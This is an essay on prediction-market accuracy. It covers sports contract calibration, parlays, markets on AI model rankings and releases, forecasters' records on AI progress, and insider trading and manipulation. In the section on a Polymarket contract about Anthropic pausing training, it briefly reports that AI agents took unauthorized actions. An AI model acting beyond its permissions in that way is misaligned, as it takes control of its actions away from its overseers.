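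Prices do not always become better calibrated as the result approaches. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi trades on professional basketball, baseball and hockey games from March to May 2026. Between four hours and half an hour before a game ended, contracts paid off about as often as their prices implied.

In the last ten minutes, the slopes rose to 1.62 in basketball, 2.05 in baseball and 4.56 in hockey. Hockey contracts that traded between 10 and 40 cents in those minutes almost never paid off. Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing bets try to limit their losses by overpaying for the other side, but says the data can't rule out other explanations.

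The result may instead come from how Moshrefi grouped the trades. Moshrefi counted the last ten minutes back from the actual end of the game, which traders could not know in advance. Suppose a hockey team is one goal behind with five minutes left and has a 15 percent chance of winning. To win, it usually has to tie the game and then win in overtime. If it does tie, the game lasts longer, and the earlier trades at 15 cents no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The trades left in that group come mostly from games without a comeback, so the 15-cent contracts nearly always lose, even if 15 cents was the right price.

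This would also explain why the distortion was smallest in basketball, where a team can take the lead in the final seconds of regulation. A fairer test would group trades by the time left on the game clock. The same problem can affect any contract that closes as soon as its event happens, because its final days are known only in hindsight.

### Multiplying prices

A parlay is a single bet that pays only if several events, called legs, all happen. If the events are independent, its fair price is the product of the legs' probabilities. For example, two legs at 50 percent each give a fair price of 25 percent.

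Moshrefi compared the price of each of 12,639 Kalshi parlays with the product of its legs' latest prices. Each parlay's legs were on different games, and all were in the period when single-game prices were well calibrated. Parlays with two to four legs typically cost the same as the product. The typical price was 7 percent above the product for parlays with eight legs and 31 percent above it for those with eleven, although fewer than 70 parlays had eleven legs.

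Parlays also won less often than their prices implied. Those priced at 30 cents won about 24 percent of the time, and those at 40 cents won about 30 percent. The markup over the product probably does not explain this gap, because most 30-cent parlays likely had only a few legs, and Moshrefi found no markup on those. The data cover just 15 days, and many parlays may have included the same popular teams, so a few upsets could have lowered the winning rate a good deal.

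People make a similar calculation when they estimate the chance of a chain of events by multiplying the prices of the steps, and small errors in those prices compound. Four steps priced at 70 cents each give a product of 24 percent, but if each step really has an 83 percent chance, as in the political example, the chance of the whole chain is about 47 percent. When the steps are unlikely, the product is too high instead. Two steps at 10 cents each give 1 percent, but if each really has a 5 percent chance, the chance of both is 0.25 percent.

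Even after each price is corrected, multiplying them gives the right answer only if the steps are independent. Suppose four steps each have a 90 percent chance of success in a good economy and a 50 percent chance in a bad one, and the two economies are equally likely. Each step then has a 70 percent chance overall. The chance that all four succeed is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.5⁴, or about 36 percent, but multiplying the four 70 percent chances gives 24 percent. If success at one step makes success at another less likely, multiplying gives an answer that is too high.

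The chance that every step happens is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened, and so on. Ordinary prices often don't provide those conditional chances. For example, a team may have a 60 percent chance of winning its semifinal and a 30 percent chance of winning the title. Multiplying the two gives 18 percent, which is too low because the 30 percent already includes the chance of winning the semifinal. The chance of winning both is 30 percent, and the team's chance of winning the final if it gets there is 30/60, or 50 percent.

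## How well have markets and forecasters predicted AI capabilities?

In the few prices on record, markets correctly picked the company that would lead a popular AI ranking when less than three weeks remained, but did badly earlier. Forecasters have greatly underestimated both AI's progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue. On other benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, they have sometimes overestimated progress and sometimes underestimated it.

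A sports match has a fixed date, a public result and rules that rarely change. Some AI questions come close to this, while others share almost none of these features.

| Kind of question | Example | What settles it | How often it comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly "best model" contest | Which company leads the ranking on November 30? | A public ranking at a set hour | Every month |
| Release date | Will OpenAI release GPT-6 by June 30? | A company's decision | Several times a year |
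| Benchmark score | How high will the best model score by December? | A published test result | Several times a year |
| Open-ended milestone | When will AI match human general intelligence? | A disputed definition, or a company's announcement | Once |

Even in the monthly contest, a company can release a new model shortly before the ranking decides the bet, whereas no new team can join a football match at half-time.

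### How votes become a ranking

The monthly contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket depend on Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into scores that work much like chess ratings. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its expected share of their head-to-head votes, counting a tie as half a vote, is

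1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 20-point lead means winning about 53 percent of the votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64 percent. Small leads are also hard to measure. Arena would need about 2,400 votes between the two models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point lead, and about 59,000 for a 4-point lead.

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, shows leads of about this size for November 9–15, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,526 points, give or take 10, after 4,273 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522, give or take 5. Anthropic's best model was fourth with 1,507. Carbon's 19-point lead over that model again means winning about 53 percent of votes between the two. If the errors in the two Google scores are independent, the chance that voters really prefer Carbon to Argon is roughly three in four.

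The contracts don't account for any of this and pay $1 for first place, however small the lead. Kalshi's rules always pick the model with the highest score, even though they first sort models by a column that allows for the margin of error. That column, called Rank (UB), places one model below another only if the other's whole error range is higher. Carbon's range was 1,516 to 1,536 and Argon's was 1,517 to 1,527, so they would share first place, and Kalshi would then break the tie by score. The model with the highest score always has at least a share of first place, because no lower-scoring model's range can lie entirely above its own.

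The outcome can also depend on whether a contract uses Arena's style-adjusted scores. Arena can adjust for features such as the length and formatting of answers, because voters tend to like long, neatly formatted ones. The main contracts use the unadjusted scores. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* lists a separate contract for December 2025 that used the adjusted scores, so a trader could have picked the right company for one contract and still lost on the other.

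A model can rank first here without being best at everything. In the same week of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's ranking for building web pages, 70 points ahead of Carbon. Claude also led the ranking for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

### Fifteen monthly winners

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists the results of both exchanges' contracts from August 2025 to October 2026. On Polymarket, where traders bet on a company, Google won the first six months, Anthropic the next eight, and Google again in October.

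These results allow a simple test of the forecasting rule that whichever company leads now will still lead later. This rule is as crude as the win-loss model in football.

| Months ahead | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| 3 | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| 6 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

The rule is hard to beat over one month but nearly useless over six months. These percentages are rough because all the errors come from just two changes of leader, in February and October 2026.

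A fair comparison with the market would need its price at the same point in every month, but news reports provide only a few of Polymarket's prices. *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race* (The Deep View, 2025) gave two in late December 2025, and *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (PredictMarketCap, 2026) gave two in March. The last two come from *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) and *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026).

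| Date of price | Contract | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Google to lead at the end of March | 74% | Lost |
| Late December 2025 | Google to lead at the end of June | 65% | Lost |
| March 24, 2026 | Anthropic to lead at the end of March | 97% | Won |
| March 24, 2026 | Anthropic to lead at the end of June | 57% | Won |
| September 27, 2026 | Google to lead at the end of October | 8% | Won |
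| October 13, 2026 | Google to lead at the end of October | 70% | Won |

The six prices have an average Brier score of 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. This is weak evidence against the market, because reporters chose which prices to publish and the large errors again come from the two changes of leader. In December the market price was wrong in the same way as the crude rule, which also favored Google for March and June. Adjusting the 74 percent price for the long wait, in the way that suits political prices, would have raised it to about 87 percent and made the error larger.

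Unlike the crude rule, a market can change its forecast during the month, as the October contract shows. On September 27, traders also expected the leader, Anthropic, to stay ahead. By October 13, with more than two weeks left, Google's price had risen from 8 to 70 percent. The rule would have gone on predicting Anthropic until the end of the month.

Kalshi's monthly contracts are harder to win because each one names a single model. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed finished first, so every Yes contract lost. Someone who correctly expected Google to win in October could still have lost money by backing the wrong Gemini model. For the same reason, adding up the prices of the listed Claude models does not give Anthropic's chance of winning.

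### The price of "best AI" at the end of 2026

Kalshi also has a contract on which company will lead Arena's ranking on December 31, 2026. According to Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, the contract uses scores without the style adjustment. If two models tie on both rank and score, the one with more votes wins. If they also tie on votes, the one released earlier wins.

The previous year's contract had already been through several favorites. When it opened in November 2024, traders expected ChatGPT to win. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, reached 35 percent for two weeks in March 2025. Gemini passed 91 percent shortly after Google released Gemini 3 and went on to win.

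Gemini began as the favorite in the 2026 contract. Octagon AI (2026) reported that its price started at 55 cents and ranged from 43 to 64 cents up to early February. Claude's price was 4 cents until January 8, when it rose to 14, and it kept rising through the spring.

| Date in 2026 | Gemini | Claude | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 48¢ | 21¢ | 14¢ | 19¢ |
| March 24 | 26¢ | 48¢ | 14¢ | 11¢ |
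| About early April | 26¢ | 51¢ | 15¢ | – |
| Mid-May | 19¢ | 59¢ | 18¢ | 7¢ |

(The mid-May prices come from Prediction Hunt, a site that tracks several exchanges. The February prices of all the listed companies added up to $1.08, so Gemini's implied probability was about 44 percent.)

Most of Claude's rise came between early February and late March. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5 and won that month's Polymarket contest. Anthropic's price also jumped 42 points on February 6 in a related Kalshi contract about which companies would top the ranking at any time in 2026, according to Octagon AI.

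Claude's rise from 4 to 48 cents does not prove that the first price was wrong. If 4 cents was correct, the chance of the price ever reaching 48 was at most 1 in 12. If the chance were higher, someone could make money on average by buying at 4 cents and selling if the price reached 48. In general, a correct price of p should reach a higher price b no more than p/b of the time. Surprises of this size should turn up now and then in a market with seven companies, especially when people look for them afterward.

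By late September, traders on Polymarket's year-end contract gave Anthropic about a 75 percent chance, according to Humphries. Polymarket uses the same ranking as Kalshi but checks it at noon Eastern time, two hours later. On November 24, Google's models held the top three places on the ranking, with Carbon on 1,539 points. (That is 13 more than in IT之家's table, perhaps because of newer votes or a different style setting.) If Google, the original favorite, is still ahead on December 31, it will have won after months in which traders preferred Anthropic.

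Very few people seem to have traded Polymarket's year-end contract. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* listed 89 traders and about $10,000 in volume by mid-June, while the monthly contract for June attracted $22 million. The year-end price may therefore reflect the opinions of a few dozen people rather than a broad market view of the AI race.

### When the wording decides the payout

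A trader can be right about which company is best at coding and still lose because of how a contract defines the winner. Kalshi has a contract on which company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026. Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* reproduces the contract's rules, which define the best model as the one ranked first for "Coding Average" on LiveBench, a testing site that regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't rely on memorized answers.

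The Coding Average combines two kinds of task, writing code and completing it. It leaves out much of what programmers now use AI for, such as working through a large project for hours. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that Kalshi will check the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31 and ignore later revisions, so the contract will pay according to that ranking even if LiveBench corrects a mistake in it that afternoon.

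The list of companies matters even more. In late August, Claude Fable 5 was first with 85.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was second with 83.94. A model from Abacus.AI, a smaller company, was fifth with 82.47. Abacus.AI had built it by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kalshi had contracts on nine companies, but not on Abacus.AI. If an unlisted company finishes first, all nine contracts pay nothing.

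In early April, a contract on Anthropic cost 59 cents, OpenAI 28 and Google 13. These prices add up to $1, which leaves no room for any other winner. 商傳媒 quotes a panel of eight that gave a company not listed in the market a 9.5 percent chance. If that is right, fair prices for the nine listed companies should add up to only 90.5 cents, and scaling the April prices to match would lower Anthropic's chance from 59 to 53 percent.

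In August, the same panel gave Anthropic a 35 percent chance and OpenAI 37 percent, while Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents. The article does not identify the panel's members, so there is little reason to trust them over the market. But the size of the gap between the panel and the market suggests how uncertain the outcome was, with four months left and several companies likely to release new models.

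### Release dates

A release date is less like a sports match, because a company chooses the date and its employees may know it in advance. The contracts are still useful, because a series of deadlines shows when traders expect the release. On March 24, 2026, traders gave GPT-5.5 a 58 percent chance of release by April 30 and an 89 percent chance by June 30, which implies a 31 percent chance of release in May or June. If OpenAI had not released it by the end of April, the chance of a release in the next two months would have been 31/42, or about 74 percent.

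In late December 2025, traders gave GPT-6 a 49 percent chance of release by the end of June 2026, and by March 24 they had lowered that to 21 percent. They were right to become more doubtful, since OpenAI's newest models on LiveBench in late August still belonged to the GPT-5.6 series. They were also right to doubt that Claude 5 would be released by April 30, which they gave a 22 percent chance. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on June 9.

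These cases are too few to show whether release-date prices are well calibrated. No published study appears to have scored AI contracts as a group. The closest result is Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's figure for Polymarket's small Tech category, which measures buyers' returns and mixes AI with other technology. A proper study would collect every AI contract, including the ones nobody wrote about, and compare prices at set times before the deadline with the results.

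### Milestones without a finish line

Market prices on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, have no track record. In late 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI in 2026. In March 2026, PredictMarketCap put the chance of an announcement before 2028 at 32 percent.

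Those contracts depend on what OpenAI says. The company could announce AGI for commercial reasons before most researchers agreed, or achieve it and avoid the term. Manifold, the play-money exchange, had a market on when AGI itself would arrive, and its traders' median estimate was about 2036. That question is more interesting, but someone will have to decide whether a particular system counts as AGI.

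Even a precisely defined forecast can be hard to check. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a longtime AI forecasting researcher, estimated a 10 percent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She defined this to mean that if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress would slow by less than 25 percent, but no company will run that experiment.

### What forecasters got wrong

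Forecasters have a longer record than the markets on benchmark scores. In August 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict how AI would do by June 2022. As he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), they expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

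Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made similar errors. The institute later checked what probability they had given to AI doing at least as well by mid-2025 as it actually did.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts and other specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
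| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' figures on the three benchmarks averaged 12 percent, and the specialists' averaged 30 percent. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50 percent over many independent questions, because results would come in above and below the forecast equally often. Both groups were too cautious about AI, and the superforecasters were more so, despite their strong record on other subjects. Because the benchmark results are closely related, they are weaker evidence than independent results would be.

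Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. On December 13, 2024, Cotra answered a survey by the forecasting organization Sage about what would happen by the end of 2025. She overestimated progress on four of the five benchmarks it covered. The exception was FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2 percent to 24 percent.

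She made her largest error on revenue. The survey asked for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies in December 2025, multiplied by 12 to give a yearly rate. She predicted $17 billion, and the answer was $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the survey, which put the previous year's figure at $4.5 billion. One of her friends thought it had been about $6.4 billion. If she had applied the same growth rate to that number, she would have predicted about $24 billion.

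Cotra also made predictions for 2026, and events have already settled some of them.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| About an 80 percent chance that AI can solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | It did. In July, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks. |
| About a 20 percent chance that AI can write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science | It can. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem. |
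| Combined yearly revenue rate of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a 20 percent chance that it is below $60 billion | Anthropic alone earned $17 billion in the third quarter, a yearly rate of $68 billion. |

(AFP reported the olympiad scores in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse*, and Fortune reported Anthropic's revenue in November.)

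Cotra gave this result a 20 percent chance, so it isn't a serious error by itself; she expected about one in five of these predictions to be wrong. But it adds to a pattern of forecasts about mathematics being too low, in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Forecasts of other abilities haven't been too low as consistently. "Forecasters underestimate AI" is therefore too simple a rule for correcting a prediction about, for example, how well AI will plan a wedding, which was also on Cotra's list of things it probably couldn't do by the end of the year.

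### Extending the trend

Simple formulas did almost as well as markets in football. The obvious formula for AI is to assume that recent progress will continue at the same rate, and some of the best-informed forecasts are close to what it predicts. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score. At the end of 2025 the best model had 154 points, and the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026, which is almost exactly one more year of the same growth.

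Forecasts of task length are harder to judge because they depend on which trend the forecaster extends. The research organization METR estimates the length of programming task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing. For Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the end of 2025, the estimate was 4 hours and 49 minutes. In early 2025, METR had found that this length doubled about every seven months over six years, but about every four months in the most recent data.

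| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Task length after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 39 hours |
| 2 months | 64 times | 308 hours |

Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Those bounds almost exactly match the slow and fast trends. She pointed out that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, so a contract on a higher number might be impossible to settle reliably, however capable the models became.

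Extending a trend would not have prevented the worst errors. Cotra had heard that AI revenue was tripling or quadrupling each year. At that rate, the survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion would have grown to $14 to 18 billion in 2025, about the same as her forecast and far below the actual $30.5 billion. Starting from $6.4 billion gives $19 to 26 billion, still too low. A trend line also could not have predicted that FrontierMath scores would jump from 2 to 24 percent in one announcement, two months after the test appeared.

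Trends on a single benchmark also have to stop, because no model can score above 100 percent, and progress usually slows as scores approach that limit. Cotra therefore expected a score of about 80 percent on the original FrontierMath problems, although her index forecast implied about 85. A forecaster who extends a straight line will tend to predict scores that are too low while a test is new and too high when models have nearly solved it. That may be one reason forecasts of different benchmarks miss in opposite directions.

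No one seems to have compared crowds with trend lines on a large set of AI questions, as Goel and colleagues did in football. The trend lines would probably do better in years of steady progress, when forecasts are least valuable.

Progress now seems to have sped up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a one-year forecast that assumed four months would be too low by a factor of eight. This problem doesn't arise in football models, because a league has a fixed number of matches to win.

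A company can also slow progress on purpose. In late November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improving AI, and OpenAI joined it in calling for slower development. No trend in past scores could have predicted either decision. Market prices can at least adjust the same day, if there is a contract on the right question and enough people trade it.

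## What happens when traders know or control the outcome?

Traders with inside knowledge usually make a price more accurate, but other traders lose money to them and may stop trading. People who control an outcome can do more damage, because they can change the event to win a bet. Others trade to move the price and mislead anyone who reads it. The price usually recovers within hours in busy markets, but in small markets the distortion can last for weeks.

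AI contracts are vulnerable to all of this because a company decides when to release a model, which model to enter in a ranking and whether to pause training, and because many of the contracts have few traders.

### Inside knowledge

In early February 2026, Kalshi's customers could bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) recounts the Wall Street Journal's later discovery that Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and that fraternity members had bet on what they heard. The Yes price fell from about 70 cents to 30, and the contract resolved as No.

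Anyone who only read the price was better informed as a result. When an event doesn't happen, a 70 percent forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.49 and a 30 percent forecast has a penalty of 0.09. But anyone who bet against the fraternity members and held their position lost all the money they had paid.

Makers, who post offers for others to accept, can protect themselves only by charging everyone more. Suppose an event has an even chance and 10 percent of takers know the outcome. Insiders buy Yes only if the event is going to happen, and everyone else buys Yes or No at random. The event will then happen in 55 percent of the cases where someone buys Yes, so a maker must charge 55 cents to break even. The same is true of No. In general, if insiders are a share z of takers, the break-even price is

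(1 + z)/2

When insiders make up 40 percent of traders, the price is 70 cents, and an ordinary trader overpays by 20 cents whichever side they bet on. If ordinary traders leave, insiders become a larger share of those who remain and the price gets worse again, until there may be no market left. Bookmakers face a similar threat in Shin's theory of insider betting, described earlier.

Bartlett and O'Hara looked for signs of this in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. They compared contracts about one company or person with contracts on broad quantities such as inflation or a stock index, where hardly anyone has decisive private information. Trades moved prices more in the markets about one company or person, and nearly all of that movement was permanent. This suggests that some traders there knew more than others, although they could have learned it through honest research.

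Makers nevertheless earned more in those markets, 1.91 cents per contract compared with 0.82 cents in the broad ones. Their average loss of 23 cents was larger than their average gain of 16 cents, but they won 63 percent of the time. They profited because takers overpaid for Yes contracts at every price level, so optimistic bettors in effect covered the makers' losses to better-informed ones.

An obscure AI contract may not attract enough optimists to keep market makers interested. If it does, the Yes price is probably somewhat too high, since Bartlett and O'Hara found this bias in contracts like these, about one company's plans.

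### Changing the event to win a bet

In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with taking bribes to rig individual pitches. They allegedly helped gamblers win bets on the speed and outcome of a pitch by throwing slower balls well outside the strike zone (Fortune, 2025). A revised indictment in February 2026 added at least five games. According to Bloomberg Law's *MLB Pitcher Used ‘Rooster’ Texts to Tip Off Bettors, US Says* (2026), prosecutors said Clase used code words in text messages and told gamblers during games what he would throw.

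On December 7, 2026, the jury convicted Clase on all four counts, including conspiracy to influence sporting contests by bribery. Associated Press' *Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026) reports that the jury convicted Ortiz of a money laundering conspiracy but acquitted him of the other three charges. Prosecutors estimated that gamblers had won at least $460,000 with the pitchers' information, according to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026).

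Well before the indictment, Major League Baseball was investigating unusually high betting during games when the two men pitched, and both had been on paid leave since July 2025. The text messages then gave prosecutors much more direct evidence than betting volumes could.

A separate Brooklyn case concerns prop bets in professional basketball, which are bets on details such as one player's statistics. Deniro Laster pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy on December 2, 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Deniro Laster Pleads Guilty in Rozier NBA Betting Case*). His was the fifth guilty plea and left former Miami Heat player Terry Rozier as the only defendant facing trial (Halvorsen, 2026, *Fifth guilty plea leaves Rozier alone for betting trial*). Prosecutors have not proved their case against Rozier, whose trial is due in February 2027. His lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that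 he did not know about the gambling scheme (NewsRadio 104.9 WBUV, 2026, *Terry Rozier's Attorneys Ask To Dismiss Charges*).

Fixing harms people who never placed a bet. A deliberately bad pitch hurts the pitcher's own team and cheats the fans. Fixing also makes the price useless for its original purpose, because a price that accurately reflects a rigged pitch can't be used to judge how well the pitcher normally throws.

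A single pitch is easy to fix because one person controls it and one bad pitch rarely decides the game. Fixing the result of a match usually requires more people, and the players have to give up a result they care about.

### Moving the price to mislead people

Someone who wants a candidate or a company to look stronger can buy the relevant contracts to raise their price, and accept a loss on the bet. This works only if other traders don't push the price back down, or if people react to the higher price before it falls.

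In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed $500 and $1,000 bets at racetracks and then cancelled them to test whether large bets influence other bettors. In a pari-mutuel pool, a large bet shortens a horse's odds, which other bettors might take as a sign that somebody knows something. Camerer compared each horse he bet on with another that had started at similar odds. His bets visibly moved the odds but had close to zero net effect on how other people bet. Some bettors seemed to treat the bets as information and others did not, and their reactions roughly cancelled out.

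Political markets have also recovered quickly. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines an apparent attack on TradeSports on October 15, 2004. One trader's large sales cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. The price was close to its old level within minutes, and a trader who bought the contracts back immediately would have lost over 10 percent.

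Outsiders don't know what that trader wanted, but the publicity may have been worth the loss. The attack took only about $20,000 and received wide press coverage. A full-page ad in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also examined New York's election betting markets between 1880 and 1944, where party officials openly took part. When newspapers accused someone of manipulating the presidential odds, the price usually returned to its earlier range within about two days. Distortions lasted longer when state and city races were included. Some of these accusations may have been false, so real news could have caused part of the movement.

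During the 2000 election, one of the researchers attacked the Iowa market himself. He traded in 11 rounds, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party's contracts to buy. The market had two linked contracts, one on who would win the most votes and one on the candidates' vote shares. When he attacked only one, the other barely moved, which suggests that traders didn't mistake the attack for news.

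In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) describe a much larger experiment on Manifold, mentioned earlier, in which random trades moved prices for weeks. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in some markets, lowered it by 5 in others and left the rest alone. The 817 markets had an average of 27 traders each, and many were about AI.

| Experiment | Size | What happened to the effect |
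|---|---|---|
| Camerer, racetracks | $500 or $1,000 per bet | Gone within about 20 minutes |
| Rhode and Strumpf, Iowa market | $3,116 in total, about 2% of trading | Half gone in 2 hours, all within 12 |
| Rasooly and Rozzi, Manifold | 5 percentage points per market | About 75% left after a week, 59% after 60 days |

(The 60-day figure leaves out markets that had already resolved.)

The Manifold result probably differs because traders there had less to compare the price with. If a contract rises from 45 to 50 percent and no other forecast exists, a trader may reasonably think the buyer knew something. When Metaculus had the same question, prices recovered 47 percent of the way in a week, compared with 23 percent on other questions, although the difference was only weakly significant. Markets with more trading also recovered faster. A small push may last longer than a large one because the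 new price still looks plausible, whereas a fall from 54 to 10 percent gives traders an obvious reason to buy.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test with real money, in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, and prices again recovered only partly.

Some AI contracts are much more vulnerable to such an attack than others. Prices in Polymarket's busy monthly contracts on the best model are probably hard to move for long, but its year-end contract had so few traders in June that it was more like a Manifold market than a presidential election market.

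### What AI companies know and decide

Employees of an AI company can have an advantage that public research cannot provide. On September 27, 2026, traders gave Google an 8 percent chance of leading Arena's ranking at the end of October. A $1,000 bet at that price would have returned $12,500. Someone at Google who knew the release schedule and the new models' test results would have known that 8 percent was too low, although they could not have been certain of winning. There is no evidence that anyone made such a bet.

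Prosecutors have charged a Google employee over other bets. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports the allegation that the employee used company data to win more than $1 million. The case appears to concern search data, so it is weak evidence about trading on plans for AI models, but it does show that inside information at a technology company can be worth a lot on these exchanges. *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi, 2026) mentions a similar allegation against an employee of the accounting firm KPMG.

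An AI company could also change an outcome with little harm to its business. If it planned to release a model on June 30 and waited until July 1, customers would hardly notice, but every Yes contract with a June 30 deadline would lose. Few employees could cause such a delay alone, but more might be able to influence a smaller decision, such as which version of a model to submit to a ranking.

Outsiders might be able to rig a close ranking, because Arena calculates its scores from public votes. In the November table quoted earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points after 4,273 votes. If Carbon was winning about half its votes, roughly 50 extra wins would have added another 4 points. A shift that size could decide a Kalshi contract that names a single model. But voters don't see which model wrote an answer, so a cheater would have to recognize Carbon's style, and Arena could discard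 suspicious votes.

### A 40 percent chance of a pause

On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) repeated the figure and called it far too high for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore. Neither the post nor the article defined a pause or said how much money people had bet.

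By September 1, Anthropic was already pausing some training and evaluations after it found that its AI agents had taken unauthorized actions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). The definition therefore matters, because 40 percent might have been too low if stopping any training run counted, but was probably much too high if the company had to stop all training.

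Anthropic announced a further delay on November 30, a month after the contract's deadline. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* (2026) says the company moved the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Traders who expected a slowdown may therefore have been right and still lost their bets. It is unclear how Polymarket resolved the contract, so we can't judge whether the 40 percent price was a good forecast.

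This contract combined all three risks. An employee who knew that a pause was coming could have gained 60 cents on each 40-cent contract within three weeks. A few executives could have decided the outcome. Anyone who wanted to alarm investors could have tried to raise the price, knowing that the exchange might publicize it. No evidence has emerged that anyone did any of these things, but readers of the headline could not rule them out.

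### Which safeguards could work for AI?

Sports leagues commonly forbid players and officials from betting on their own games, and some employers now have similar rules. Apple restricted its employees' use of prediction markets in November 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). Exchanges can also punish insiders. Bartlett and O'Hara note that Kalshi has penalized at least two: a candidate who bet on his own election and someone at a media company who traded on unpublished material. In February 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator that oversees Kalshi, issued its first advisory on insider trading in prediction markets.

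AI companies should adopt such bans, but bans won't stop people from passing on tips. Clase helped other people win bets, and the fraternity members in the Bezos case were not part of the family. Contractors, outside testers and cloud providers may also know an AI company's plans, so a rule that covers only employees would leave out many people with useful information.

Monitoring could catch some of those people. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Bartlett and O'Hara's results partly support him. In markets about one company or person, heavy trading in one direction at prices between 30 and 70 cents tended to predict both the outcome and makers' losses.

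However, the same pattern could come from a public rumor or from someone's careful research. In a separate study cited by Bartlett and O'Hara, Mitts and Ofir flagged over 210,000 suspicious account-market pairs, with about $143 million in unusual profits. The average profit was less than $700 per pair, and there are far too many pairs to investigate one by one. Baseball officials could compare betting on Clase with betting on hundreds of other pitchers, but an exchange has no similar comparison for the first contract on whether Anthropic will pause training.

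Limits on easily fixed bets are probably the most useful idea to borrow. After the indictment, baseball announced a $200 limit on bets on individual pitches and excluded them from parlays, according to Syracuse Law Review. At decimal odds of 1.90, a winning $200 bet earns $180, so it would take more than 2,500 of them to win $460,000. Parlays multiply the odds, so a $200 bet combining five rigged pitches at those odds would otherwise return about $4,950.

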